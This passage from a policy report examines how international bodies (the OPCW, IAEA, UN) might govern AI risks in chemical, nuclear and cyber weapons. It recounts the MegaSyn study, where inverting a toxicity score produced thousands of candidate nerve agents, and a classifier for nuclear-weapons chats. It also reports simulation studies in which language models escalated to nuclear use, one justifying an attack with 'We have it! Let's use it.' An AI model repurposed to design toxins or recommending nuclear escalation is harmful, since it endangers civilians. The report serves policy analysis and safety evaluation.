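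Every year companies tell a national authority what they made, and the authority sends a declaration to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW then chooses sites to visit, partly at random. It gives two days' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five for a Schedule 3 or unlisted one. The inspectors compare the equipment and production records with the declaration, look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and can take samples. Any discrepancy that the government cannot explain goes to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states.

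A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No government used this power in the treaty's first quarter-century, though it is formally among the strongest in arms control.

Governments prefer to ask for clarification, which commits them to much less. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that the five European governments sent Russia such a request over Navalny in March 2026, and that Mauritania, Chad and Benin had earlier sent one to Sudan. On the alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, the Director-General reminded the Council that OPCW staff have no authority to act on their own initiative, so a member has to ask first.

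### The MegaSyn study

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons came several years ago from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had invited the company to speak at its conference. The company searched for new medicines with MegaSyn, a program that proposed molecules, scored them, and normally gave lower scores to any it predicted would be toxic. For the talk, the researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity.

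In under six hours the program generated about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, including VX, and many others were new. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

They made none of the molecules and did not examine whether anyone could. The toxicity scores were predictions from data on other molecules, so some of the 40,000 are probably much less dangerous than predicted. Even if a prediction is correct, anyone trying to make a weapon would have to find a way of making the substance, buy the ingredients and equipment, and survive the work. The product would then have to keep in storage and spread in a form that reaches people. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had its own sarin plant, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed about a dozen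 people, though it injured many more.

The headline number is therefore a poor measure of danger. Known nerve agents are lethal enough for almost any attacker, and a terrorist group gains little from thousands of alternatives that would be at least as hard to make. New molecules are more useful to a government that wants an agent not covered by inspections or detectors, and such a government would also have the chemists to make one.

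### Unlisted ingredients and remote laboratories

AI can also help plan how to make a molecule, a step that MegaSyn's users left out. A retrosynthesis program works backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients and proposes a series of reactions for making it. Pharmaceutical companies use such programs to plan how to make new drugs. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group of outside experts, warns that these programs can make it technically easier and quicker to plan the synthesis of toxic chemicals.

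They could also undermine the schedules. According to the report, thousands of chemical relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. An AI tool might find a way to make a known agent from unlisted ingredients. Both would remain illegal under the general purpose criterion, but an exporter who checks orders against a list would find no match, and a company might have nothing to declare.

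Members can add chemicals to the schedules but have rarely done so. Their first additions came in 2019, when they listed the Novichok nerve agents, more than a year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. Software can propose candidate chemicals far faster than members have listed them.

In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The working group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. In a self-driving laboratory, AI software also reads each result and chooses the next experiment. With either, someone could in principle design a molecule in one country and have it made in another without doing any laboratory work themselves.

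Purchases of ingredients and equipment, or the recruitment of specialists, have traditionally revealed chemical weapons programmes. The working group expects those signs to be incomplete once customers can rent the equipment and software supplies some of the skill. The treaty's declaration thresholds make this worse because they suit factories that produce chemicals by the tonne. A robotic laboratory typically works with very small amounts and may never have to declare anything.

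On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American company that presented its work to the group in September 2025, makes medicines in small modular units close to patients. Its software can guide people without expert training through a chemical synthesis step by step. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) reports that a six-month pilot delivered about 12,000 doses of seven drugs. Members of the group asked about misuse, and the conclusion from the discussion was that guided synthesis is easier to carry out but that designing the process still takes expertise.

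The group's automation specialists agreed that self-driving laboratories were still largely confined to research, and that making and handling toxic chemicals still required a great deal of human skill, which limited the immediate risk. They made that assessment in autumn 2025, and both chemistry software and general-purpose models have advanced since. But using a robot to mix harmless solutions is still poor preparation for making nerve agent in quantity, which also requires a sealed production line that better software does not by itself provide.

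Automation can also create evidence, because a cloud laboratory can record who ordered which experiment and when. The laboratory can also refuse a job, much as a DNA manufacturer can refuse an order. Some of the most useful evidence of a weapons project may then be in a company's server logs, which the OPCW has no routine right to see.

### The working group's 16 recommendations

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had been following AI for more than a decade when the Director-General created a Temporary Working Group on the subject. The group had 15 members from 14 member states, drawn from the board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. During its one-year term in 2025, it met in full three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, held online meetings every two weeks for much of the year, and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States paid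 for its activities and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, an unusual combination of sponsors for work on AI and weapons.

The group published its report in March 2026. It reached its 16 recommendations by consensus, and most concern how the OPCW itself should use AI.

| Area | Number | What the OPCW should do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 2 | Keep following AI in general and automated laboratories in particular |
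| Outreach | 4 | Work with other organisations; list and contact software vendors; build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals; draw up signs of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process declarations, spot anomalies and identify chemicals |
| Readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists; train inspectors with simulations; build a secure chatbot; map possible new threats |
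| Help for member states | 2 | Offer training; pair countries experienced in AI with less experienced ones |

The first two areas come closest to the work of an AI agency. For monitoring, the group suggests regular assessments by OPCW staff, meetings of experts, or smaller groups of the advisory board. One of its reasons is that the OPCW's expertise is in chemistry, while many of the advances that matter to it happen outside that field.

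Under the more concrete proposal on vendors, OPCW staff would keep an up-to-date list of companies and open-source projects that offer AI tools for planning chemical syntheses, paying special attention to tools that don't check users' identities. They would then contact the vendors, explain the treaty and encourage safeguards. The report discusses checking who users are, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals, and testing tools for dangerous capabilities before release, which is a form of capability evaluation. The OPCW could recommend such an evaluation to a vendor but not require it, and an open-source tool that people have already downloaded may have no vendor able to carry one out.

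National authorities would receive a list of signs of misuse. The report's examples include requests for listed or highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, unusual patterns of questions, and attempts to hide behind anonymous access to a service. A morbidly curious student could trigger some of these signs and a careful state programme could avoid them all, so the list would be more useful for deciding what to investigate than for proving misuse. The group wants to develop the list in workshops with national experts and update it as the technology changes.

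The group also makes recommendations about the OPCW's own operations. Members submit declarations in several languages, and the group proposes an AI system that would turn old and new ones into searchable data, with a human expert checking the results. It also wants simulations of chemical plants for training inspectors, and a chatbot on a secure system with no outside connection. The OPCW would gain staff who understand AI models, but no influence over the companies that develop them.

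Among its training recommendations, the group suggests that the OPCW use AI to map chemicals related to known agents, including possible routes from unlisted ingredients, so that it can anticipate new threats. This would resemble the MegaSyn exercise, but with a defensive aim. The map would be sensitive, because people seeking chemical weapons could use it to find gaps in the schedules.

The group chose to concentrate on developments directly relevant to the OPCW and left aside "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". That made sense for a body with a year to advise an inspectorate, but it means the report cannot settle whether far more capable models would need a new agency.

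At the September meeting, one subgroup discussed a governance framework connected to the treaty, with guardrails for high-risk AI, particularly generative models that could be used to cause harm. The final report's 16 recommendations include no such framework. The report acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and proposes that it take part in other organisations' discussions and perhaps contribute to certification standards.

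### The response in The Hague

The Director-General presented the report to the Executive Council on 10 March 2026. He called it relevant and up to date and hoped members would use it as a basis for discussion, but did not yet endorse it. The Scientific Advisory Board first had to adopt it formally, and the Board's next session was due in May.

The Council had made emerging technologies a permanent agenda item in 2024, as the OPCW (2024) announced that November. When the Council discussed the item in March, staff briefed members on the group's work and 18 delegations made statements. The Council made no decision on the recommendations.

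The statements suggest where members might disagree. *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) welcomed the report, called for experts to monitor AI continuously and offered further voluntary funding. India (2026) only took note of the recommendations. It wanted members to consult on them first, and to consider what they would cost and how they might change the priorities and structure of the OPCW's staff. It also insisted that humans keep control of any AI used in verification. Both positions are compatible with a modest programme of monitoring and training, but India's would make it harder for the OPCW to become a regulator without members noticing.

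The working group's leaders, Hotchkiss and Mousannif, describe its analysis in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* as purely scientific and technical, and they leave political questions such as these to the Director-General and member states. The OPCW is already doing some of what the group proposes. China and the OPCW held a workshop in Shanghai in June 2025 for 39 participants from 28 member states, and according to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), a similar event will take place every year. Participants saw the OPCW's role as providing technical information and training.

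### Interpreting the mandate or changing it

The OPCW can follow AI research, talk to software companies and publish warning signs under its existing powers. The treaty provides for a scientific advisory board and instructs the organisation to consider using advances in science and technology for verification. The OPCW has already begun contacts with AI developers. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a group concerned with existential risks from AI, lists IBM and Google DeepMind among the participants in an OPCW expert meeting in April 2024.

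The treaty can also reach AI companies through national law, and more directly than the BWC does. Its ban on assistance covers help to "anyone", which the BWC's wording does not. Members must make it a crime for people and companies under their jurisdiction to do what the treaty forbids states to do. A developer that knowingly helped a customer make sarin would therefore be committing a crime in any country that had passed such a law. A developer whose safeguards merely failed would probably not be breaking the law, as under the BWC, unless its government had set a standard for safeguards.

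Inspecting models is much harder to fit into the existing text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, since a model is neither a toxic chemical nor a munition. The detailed rules on declarations and routine inspections cover chemicals and the facilities that make them, and there are no equivalent rules for software or computing power.

A challenge inspection can take place anywhere, so a member that believed another was using a model to design nerve agents for war could request an inspection of the building where the work was going on. But the treaty lets the inspected government protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the measures it expressly permits include logging off computer systems. The inspectors could negotiate for more access, and the government would have to make a reasonable effort to answer their concerns, but they might still leave without seeing what was on the computers.

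The OPCW's members have extended its work before without amending the treaty. In June 2018 they voted to have it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, which it had not previously done. That decision is the best precedent for giving the OPCW a role in AI, though a limited one. The Director-General explained in March 2026 that it did not authorise similar investigations in other countries, which members would have to approve case by case.

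A comparable decision on AI could plausibly ask members to report on how they regulate chemical design software, or tell OPCW staff to test models that companies volunteer. It could hardly force an unwilling government to open its companies' models to inspectors. That would need an amendment, which a single negative vote at an amendment conference can defeat. The treaty has a simpler procedure for technical changes such as updating the schedules, but few governments would accept that inspecting AI companies qualifies.

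There are also practical objections. The group recommended that the OPCW hire data scientists and software engineers, so it would start well behind the companies it was supposed to assess. Frontier models also raise questions about biology and hacking, over which the OPCW has no special claim to authority. If it had authority over only the chemical part, the same company would face one inspector for chemical weapons and others for everything else.

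### Dividing the work with an AI agency

An AI agency would most obviously duplicate the OPCW's work in monitoring and outreach. If both bodies surveyed AI chemistry tools and listed signs of misuse, vendors would receive two sets of advice that might conflict. The OPCW has the better claim to monitor the specialised tools, many of which, like the protein-design programs, would fall outside the remit of an agency confined to frontier AI.

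The OPCW could supply some of the chemical expertise the agency would need for its own tests, since it has inspectors, a network of designated laboratories and rules for handling confidential information. However, it could not freely share the production data that companies and governments gave it for verifying the CWC. Many of them would object if it passed those data to another organisation with different members.

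As in biology, the agency would add access to the models and the power to require safeguards. With the right agreements, it could also see AI companies' and cloud laboratories' records of suspicious requests, which OPCW inspectors cannot routinely see. But even after a warning from the agency, the present treaty would still require a member state to request a challenge inspection, and governments have been very reluctant to do that.

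## Nuclear weapons: material, knowledge and command are three separate questions

Researchers often take the IAEA as a model for an AI agency, but the IAEA has no authority over nuclear weapons. Its inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, mostly in countries without nuclear weapons, and no treaty lets them examine how the United States or Russia would order a launch. The nine nuclear-armed states run their own command and control systems and disclose very little about them.

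AI could help someone obtain the material for a bomb or explain how to build one. It could also become part of the command systems through which a nuclear-armed government decides whether to use its bombs. Safeguards deal with the material, and export controls and secrecy laws deal with the knowledge, but hardly any international rules deal with command.

### Material that inspectors can weigh

A nuclear explosive needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and weapon designers usually want about 90 per cent. Enriching it to that level takes hundreds or thousands of centrifuges running for months. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and extracting it requires a chemical plant with heavy radiation shielding.

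Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) allow inspections at civilian facilities that they choose themselves. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and safeguards there cover only particular sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first weapon in 2006.

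Inspectors work rather like auditors. For each part of a plant they calculate:

*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − measured closing stock*

Every measurement has some error, so the difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, and inspectors have to judge whether it is too large to be a mistake. They compare it with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A small research reactor is easy to audit, but at a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals, cameras and extra inspections. More than 140 states have accepted an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and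 look for traces of undeclared work. IAEA members drew it up after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had been hiding a weapons programme.

Safeguards detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically stop it, and a government can expel inspectors, as North Korea did. Safeguards still have an advantage over anything available in biology, because the essential ingredient of a nuclear weapon is scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh. Someone who gets a description of a centrifuge from an AI model still has to enrich the uranium.

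An American experiment suggests that design knowledge was not the main obstacle to building a bomb even in the 1960s. Between 1964 and 1967, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had a few young physicists, with doctorates but no weapons experience, try to design one from public sources. The laboratory judged their design credible, though they did not have to obtain plutonium or build the device.

To take invented numbers, suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough highly enriched uranium and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of turning it into a working bomb. Its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. An AI model that doubled the group's chance of building the bomb would raise the overall chance to 1 in 50,000, but the group would still need the uranium. Help with design and engineering would be far more useful to a government that already has enriched uranium.

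AI might also make fissile material somewhat easier to get, for example by helping engineers improve a centrifuge or helping a purchasing network disguise its orders. A government would still have to build an enrichment plant and run it for months without anyone noticing. Inspectors can use AI too, and the IAEA has studied software that picks out suspicious moments in hours of surveillance footage.

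Radiological weapons don't fit this pattern, although company policies and laws usually list them beside nuclear ones. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, perhaps from a hospital's radiotherapy machine, and needs neither plutonium nor enriched uranium. Safeguards do not cover most radioactive sources of this kind, and the IAEA's code of conduct on protecting them is voluntary. A dirty bomb would probably kill few people but could make part of a city unusable, so it might well pass California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage.

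### Knowledge: an exam that only a government can mark

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, consists of 48 governments that agree on which nuclear exports need a licence. Its guidelines cover technical data and assistance as well as equipment, with exemptions for basic science and public information. The guidelines are voluntary, and each member applies them through its own licensing system.

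An engineer who emails centrifuge drawings to a foreign customer clearly needs an export licence, but it is much less clear how export rules apply when an AI model assembles comparable instructions from published papers for a user whose location is unknown to the company that runs the model.

American law is stricter about weapons design. The Atomic Energy Act treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no government contacts. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the courts never settled whether the rule was constitutional. A language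 model that combined public physics in the same way could produce secret information without anyone leaking anything.

Because of this secrecy, a private company cannot fully evaluate its own model's nuclear knowledge. Outsiders might worry about a fluent design that would never work and overlook a short remark that solved a real difficulty. A weapons specialist could tell the difference but could not explain it to anyone without a security clearance.

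In April 2024 Anthropic began working on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. For a year, NNSA staff tested Claude models for dangerous knowledge in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that in October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

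NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate conversations about building weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy, written at a level of secrecy that allowed the company's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a second AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered the announcement on 21 August 2025. Because NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had users' privacy to protect, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

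The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts concerned weapons, whereas almost no real conversations do. A set of 300 prompts would have included only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms among 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be nearly 4 per cent, or almost 40,000 wrong flags per million similar harmless conversations.

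Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, and it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Software that summarised several flagged conversations together then identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

All these results concern the detection of suspicious conversations. They don't show how much Claude could help a weapons designer, and NNSA could hardly publish a detailed answer to that question. The arrangement also depends on an American company and an American agency trusting each other. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to let NNSA staff examine its unreleased models. Like anyone else, NNSA can download and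 test a model with open weights, but it cannot make people who run that model on their own computers keep a classifier switched on.

This would be harder still for an international agency, because its staff would come from many countries and the NPT forbids its nuclear-armed members to help states without nuclear weapons to make them. A partial precedent for checking without revealing secrets is the equipment that the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on from 1996 to 2002. It would have let inspectors confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium by taking the sensitive measurements internally and showing only a green or red light. Similarly, a weapons laboratory could test an AI model and tell an agency only whether it had passed. But inspectors could hope to check the plutonium equipment before using it, whereas the agency would have to trust the laboratory staff's judgement.

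### Command: warnings, advice and orders

Nuclear command and control includes the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the staff who interpret their data, the plans and advice that reach a leader, and the communications that carry an order to submarines, bombers and missile crews. States could use AI at any of these stages without giving it the power to launch a weapon.

Warning software has to recognise an event that has never happened. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that developers have little data with which to train or check it, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. Even a system that wrongly reported an attack only once in a million assessments would raise a false alarm about every two years if it assessed its data once a minute, or 525,600 times a year.

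Older technology also produced false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five. The error probably came from sunlight reflecting off clouds, and modern image recognition might have avoided it. But a modern system could also make a different error and produce a convincing explanation for it.

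A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take much less. Faster analysis could leave a leader more of that time to think. The gain would disappear if military planners came to expect faster decisions, or if each side feared that the other could use its systems to act first.

Mennesson and Harjani also warn that people under pressure may rely too heavily on an AI system's recommendation that looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. An adversary could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, and secrecy makes such tampering hard to find. A president who sees only a software summary still makes the decision, but from facts and options that the software selected.

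Mistakes of this kind could compound. If one government puts its bombers on alert because of a mistaken warning, the other government's software will correctly report that bombers are on alert. Its leaders may then put their own bombers on alert, which seems to confirm the original warning.

### Language models in simulated crises

Outside researchers cannot test real command systems, so they have put commercially available language models in charge of simulated countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight invented nations interact for 14 simulated days. One model played all eight in each game, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that the events were simulated.

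Rivera and colleagues ran five models through three starting situations, ten times each. All the models escalated early on, and none significantly de-escalated over a game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did. For a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, about 7 per cent of actions were nuclear attacks, and the reason it generated for one was "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept, and all five models are now long out of date.

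*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a fictional US–China crisis that offered no nuclear options. Models and humans agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or only state a team's decisions.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that such findings had caused too much alarm. They repeated part of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral 7B. Lowering the setting that controls randomness cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to consider de-escalation cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. But if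 a few words can reduce escalation this much, a few careless ones might increase it. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims when they escalated less, which military planners would want to know.

The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-sided crises as leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Payne also built in accidents, in which a nuclear move could by chance become more extreme, and only the side that made it would know the escalation was unintended.

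At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had no deadline and lost all four of those games. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six out of eight. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but already extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

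Payne's rules partly explain this. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. Some scenarios also included a warning that the player's opportunity might not return. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-5.2's change came from time pressure alone. A model that seems cautious in a test may still behave differently when time is short, as it is in real nuclear crises.

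Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler method on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision, and eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

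| Study | Models | Task | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five, including GPT-4 | Eight nations, 14 simulated days | At most 0.21% of actions for the four safety-trained models, about 7% for the untrained one |
| Elbaum and Panter, 2025 | Mistral 7B | The same game, without an initial conflict | 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per game, none with the de-escalation prompt |
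| Payne, 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 two-sided crises | Tactical use in 95% of games; a model reached all-out war three times |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Eight American and Chinese models | Multiple-choice questions | Use in under 2% of escalation answers, threats in 8–22%, depending on the model |

The two 2026 studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rules and deadlines probably explain much of the remaining difference.

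Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for real command systems is that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once might take the answer for the model's settled advice. Models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine rather than bias.

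The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice questions leave out much of what diplomats do, such as sending private messages, making conditional offers and asking for more information. All these experiments tested general models, without classified data, military software or a human making the final decision. They are reasonable evidence that an off-the-shelf model can give erratic advice in a crisis, but very weak evidence about how often a real command system would fail.

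### Promises that stop at the launch decision

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, and it covered only the decision itself. Either government could add AI to its warning systems or let software draft a leader's options without breaking the promise. According to Jensen and colleagues, the seven nuclear-armed states other than Israel and North Korea have all accepted human control over nuclear use in some form.

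Most other countries wanted to go further. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect and to report on them voluntarily.

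No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. As Mennesson and Harjani report, Russia considered the debate premature because nuclear-armed states had not yet discussed the subject among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the text overlooked nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, as well as differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose.

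Most of these governments had already accepted human control over launch, so they were evidently objecting to wider scrutiny. France and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution even though they come closest to the Assembly's position. Their stated policy, which the resolution quotes, extends human control to actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision, which appears to include warning and advice.

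Resolution 80/58, also from December 2025, deals with military AI in general and led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the talks as the first such meeting under UN auspices. Most of the discussion concerned conventional warfare, including an AI system that had helped American forces choose targets in Iran earlier that year. Many speakers insisted that humans must make decisions about nuclear use. The United States did not attend, Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and participants agreed on little beyond the value of further talks.

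The Assembly also asked the parties to existing treaties to work on the problem. The obvious forum is the NPT's review conference, which normally takes place every five years and was due again in New York in spring 2026. It brings together the five recognised nuclear-armed states and nearly all other states, but India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty. The conference also works by consensus, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document because of disputes unrelated to AI. Even uncontroversial wording on human control could therefore fail if the parties disagree about other issues.

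The 75 parties to the newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons can agree more easily because none of them has nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, at their first review conference, they warned about AI in command and early-warning systems and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

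Resolution 80/23 put its subject back on the General Assembly's agenda for the session that opened in autumn 2026. But the draft AI resolution that drew attention that November came from a different committee and excludes military uses. Russia proposed it, and North Korea was among its co-sponsors, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions according to Kommersant and 47 according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The European Union and the United States objected, and the United States opposes central international control of AI. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

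Agreements between rivals may offer a better starting point. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could cover AI errors without requiring either side to reveal how its software works.

### How far a civilian agency could go

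States have usually kept military matters out of general AI governance. The General Assembly confined its scientific panel on AI to non-military subjects, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The nuclear-armed states, including the two that host most frontier developers, would probably refuse to join an AI agency that claimed authority over nuclear command.

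Armed forces are adopting versions of the same models that companies sell to everyone else. A civilian agency could test those models without access to military sites or classified information. Jensen and colleagues built their scenarios from published scholarship and released the prompts and answers. However, they warn that a model given its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the one they tested. A civilian agency is unlikely to see the version that a nuclear command uses.

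An AI agency would duplicate the IAEA's work on nuclear material only if it tracked uranium and plutonium itself, which it has no reason to do. It would need an agreed way to pass information to the IAEA, because an AI company may notice a customer's persistent questions about centrifuge rotors long before inspectors see a centrifuge. The IAEA could compare such a tip with what the customer's country had declared.

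On weapons knowledge, the agency would risk repeating what NNSA already does for Anthropic. It would need at least one nuclear-armed government to run the secret part of each test, and preferably several, since Chinese and American developers would not trust a verdict from each other's government. It could then tell other governments whether a model on sale to their citizens has passed. Very few countries have a weapons laboratory, and the rest have no independent way to find out.

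A new agency would duplicate little existing work in nuclear command, because no international body has authority there. To inspect command systems, it would need access from governments that would not support even a non-binding resolution. It could, however, run public tests of whether a model's advice changes when someone repeats a question, or becomes more violent as a deadline approaches. Defence ministries could ignore the results, but they would have them before buying the model.

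## Cyberattacks: voluntary norms for states and a fast-moving capability in private hands

Biological and chemical weapons are illegal for almost every government, and only nine governments have nuclear weapons. But many governments break into foreign computer systems, and no treaty forbids them to have the tools to do it. States have instead agreed on how they should behave in cyberspace and how they should help one another prosecute criminals. They wrote most of these rules before any AI model could break into a network, and none of the rules provides for inspections.

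### Eleven norms and an argument about law

A UN group of government experts wrote 11 voluntary norms in 2015, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus. Under three of them, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful attacks. Under the other eight, states should cooperate on security, weigh the evidence before blaming anyone, share information about criminals and terrorists, and respect human rights online. They should also protect their own infrastructure, help others whose infrastructure is under attack, secure supply chains and curb the spread of malicious tools, and encourage people to report software flaws.

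These norms apply whatever tool a state uses. A government that sends an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps of a task with little supervision) into a foreign power grid breaks the same norm as one that employs human hackers. But the norms address states, and none covers what an AI developer should test or withhold. The closest norm concerns malicious tools, and it is hard to classify a model that millions of people use to write ordinary software as a malicious tool.

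Nobody checks whether states comply with the norms, either. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, observes that states have often ignored them, citing the apparently widespread practice of planting malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. Meyer advises ICT4Peace, a Swiss non-profit that wants governments to review one another's conduct, as they do in the UN Human Rights Council, but states have not agreed to this.

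International law, unlike the norms, is binding. A series of UN reports affirms that it applies in cyberspace, but how it applies is much less clear. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* explains that states disagree about whether a cyberattack can count as an "armed attack", which would entitle the victim to use force in self-defence. Most want to clarify how the laws of war protect civilian computers, but others refuse to discuss the subject at the UN because they think doing so would legitimise cyberwar. Most governments see no need for a new treaty, though Cuba and some others want one. Russia pressed for binding agreements again in July, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association.

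### Crime treaties and hacking for hire

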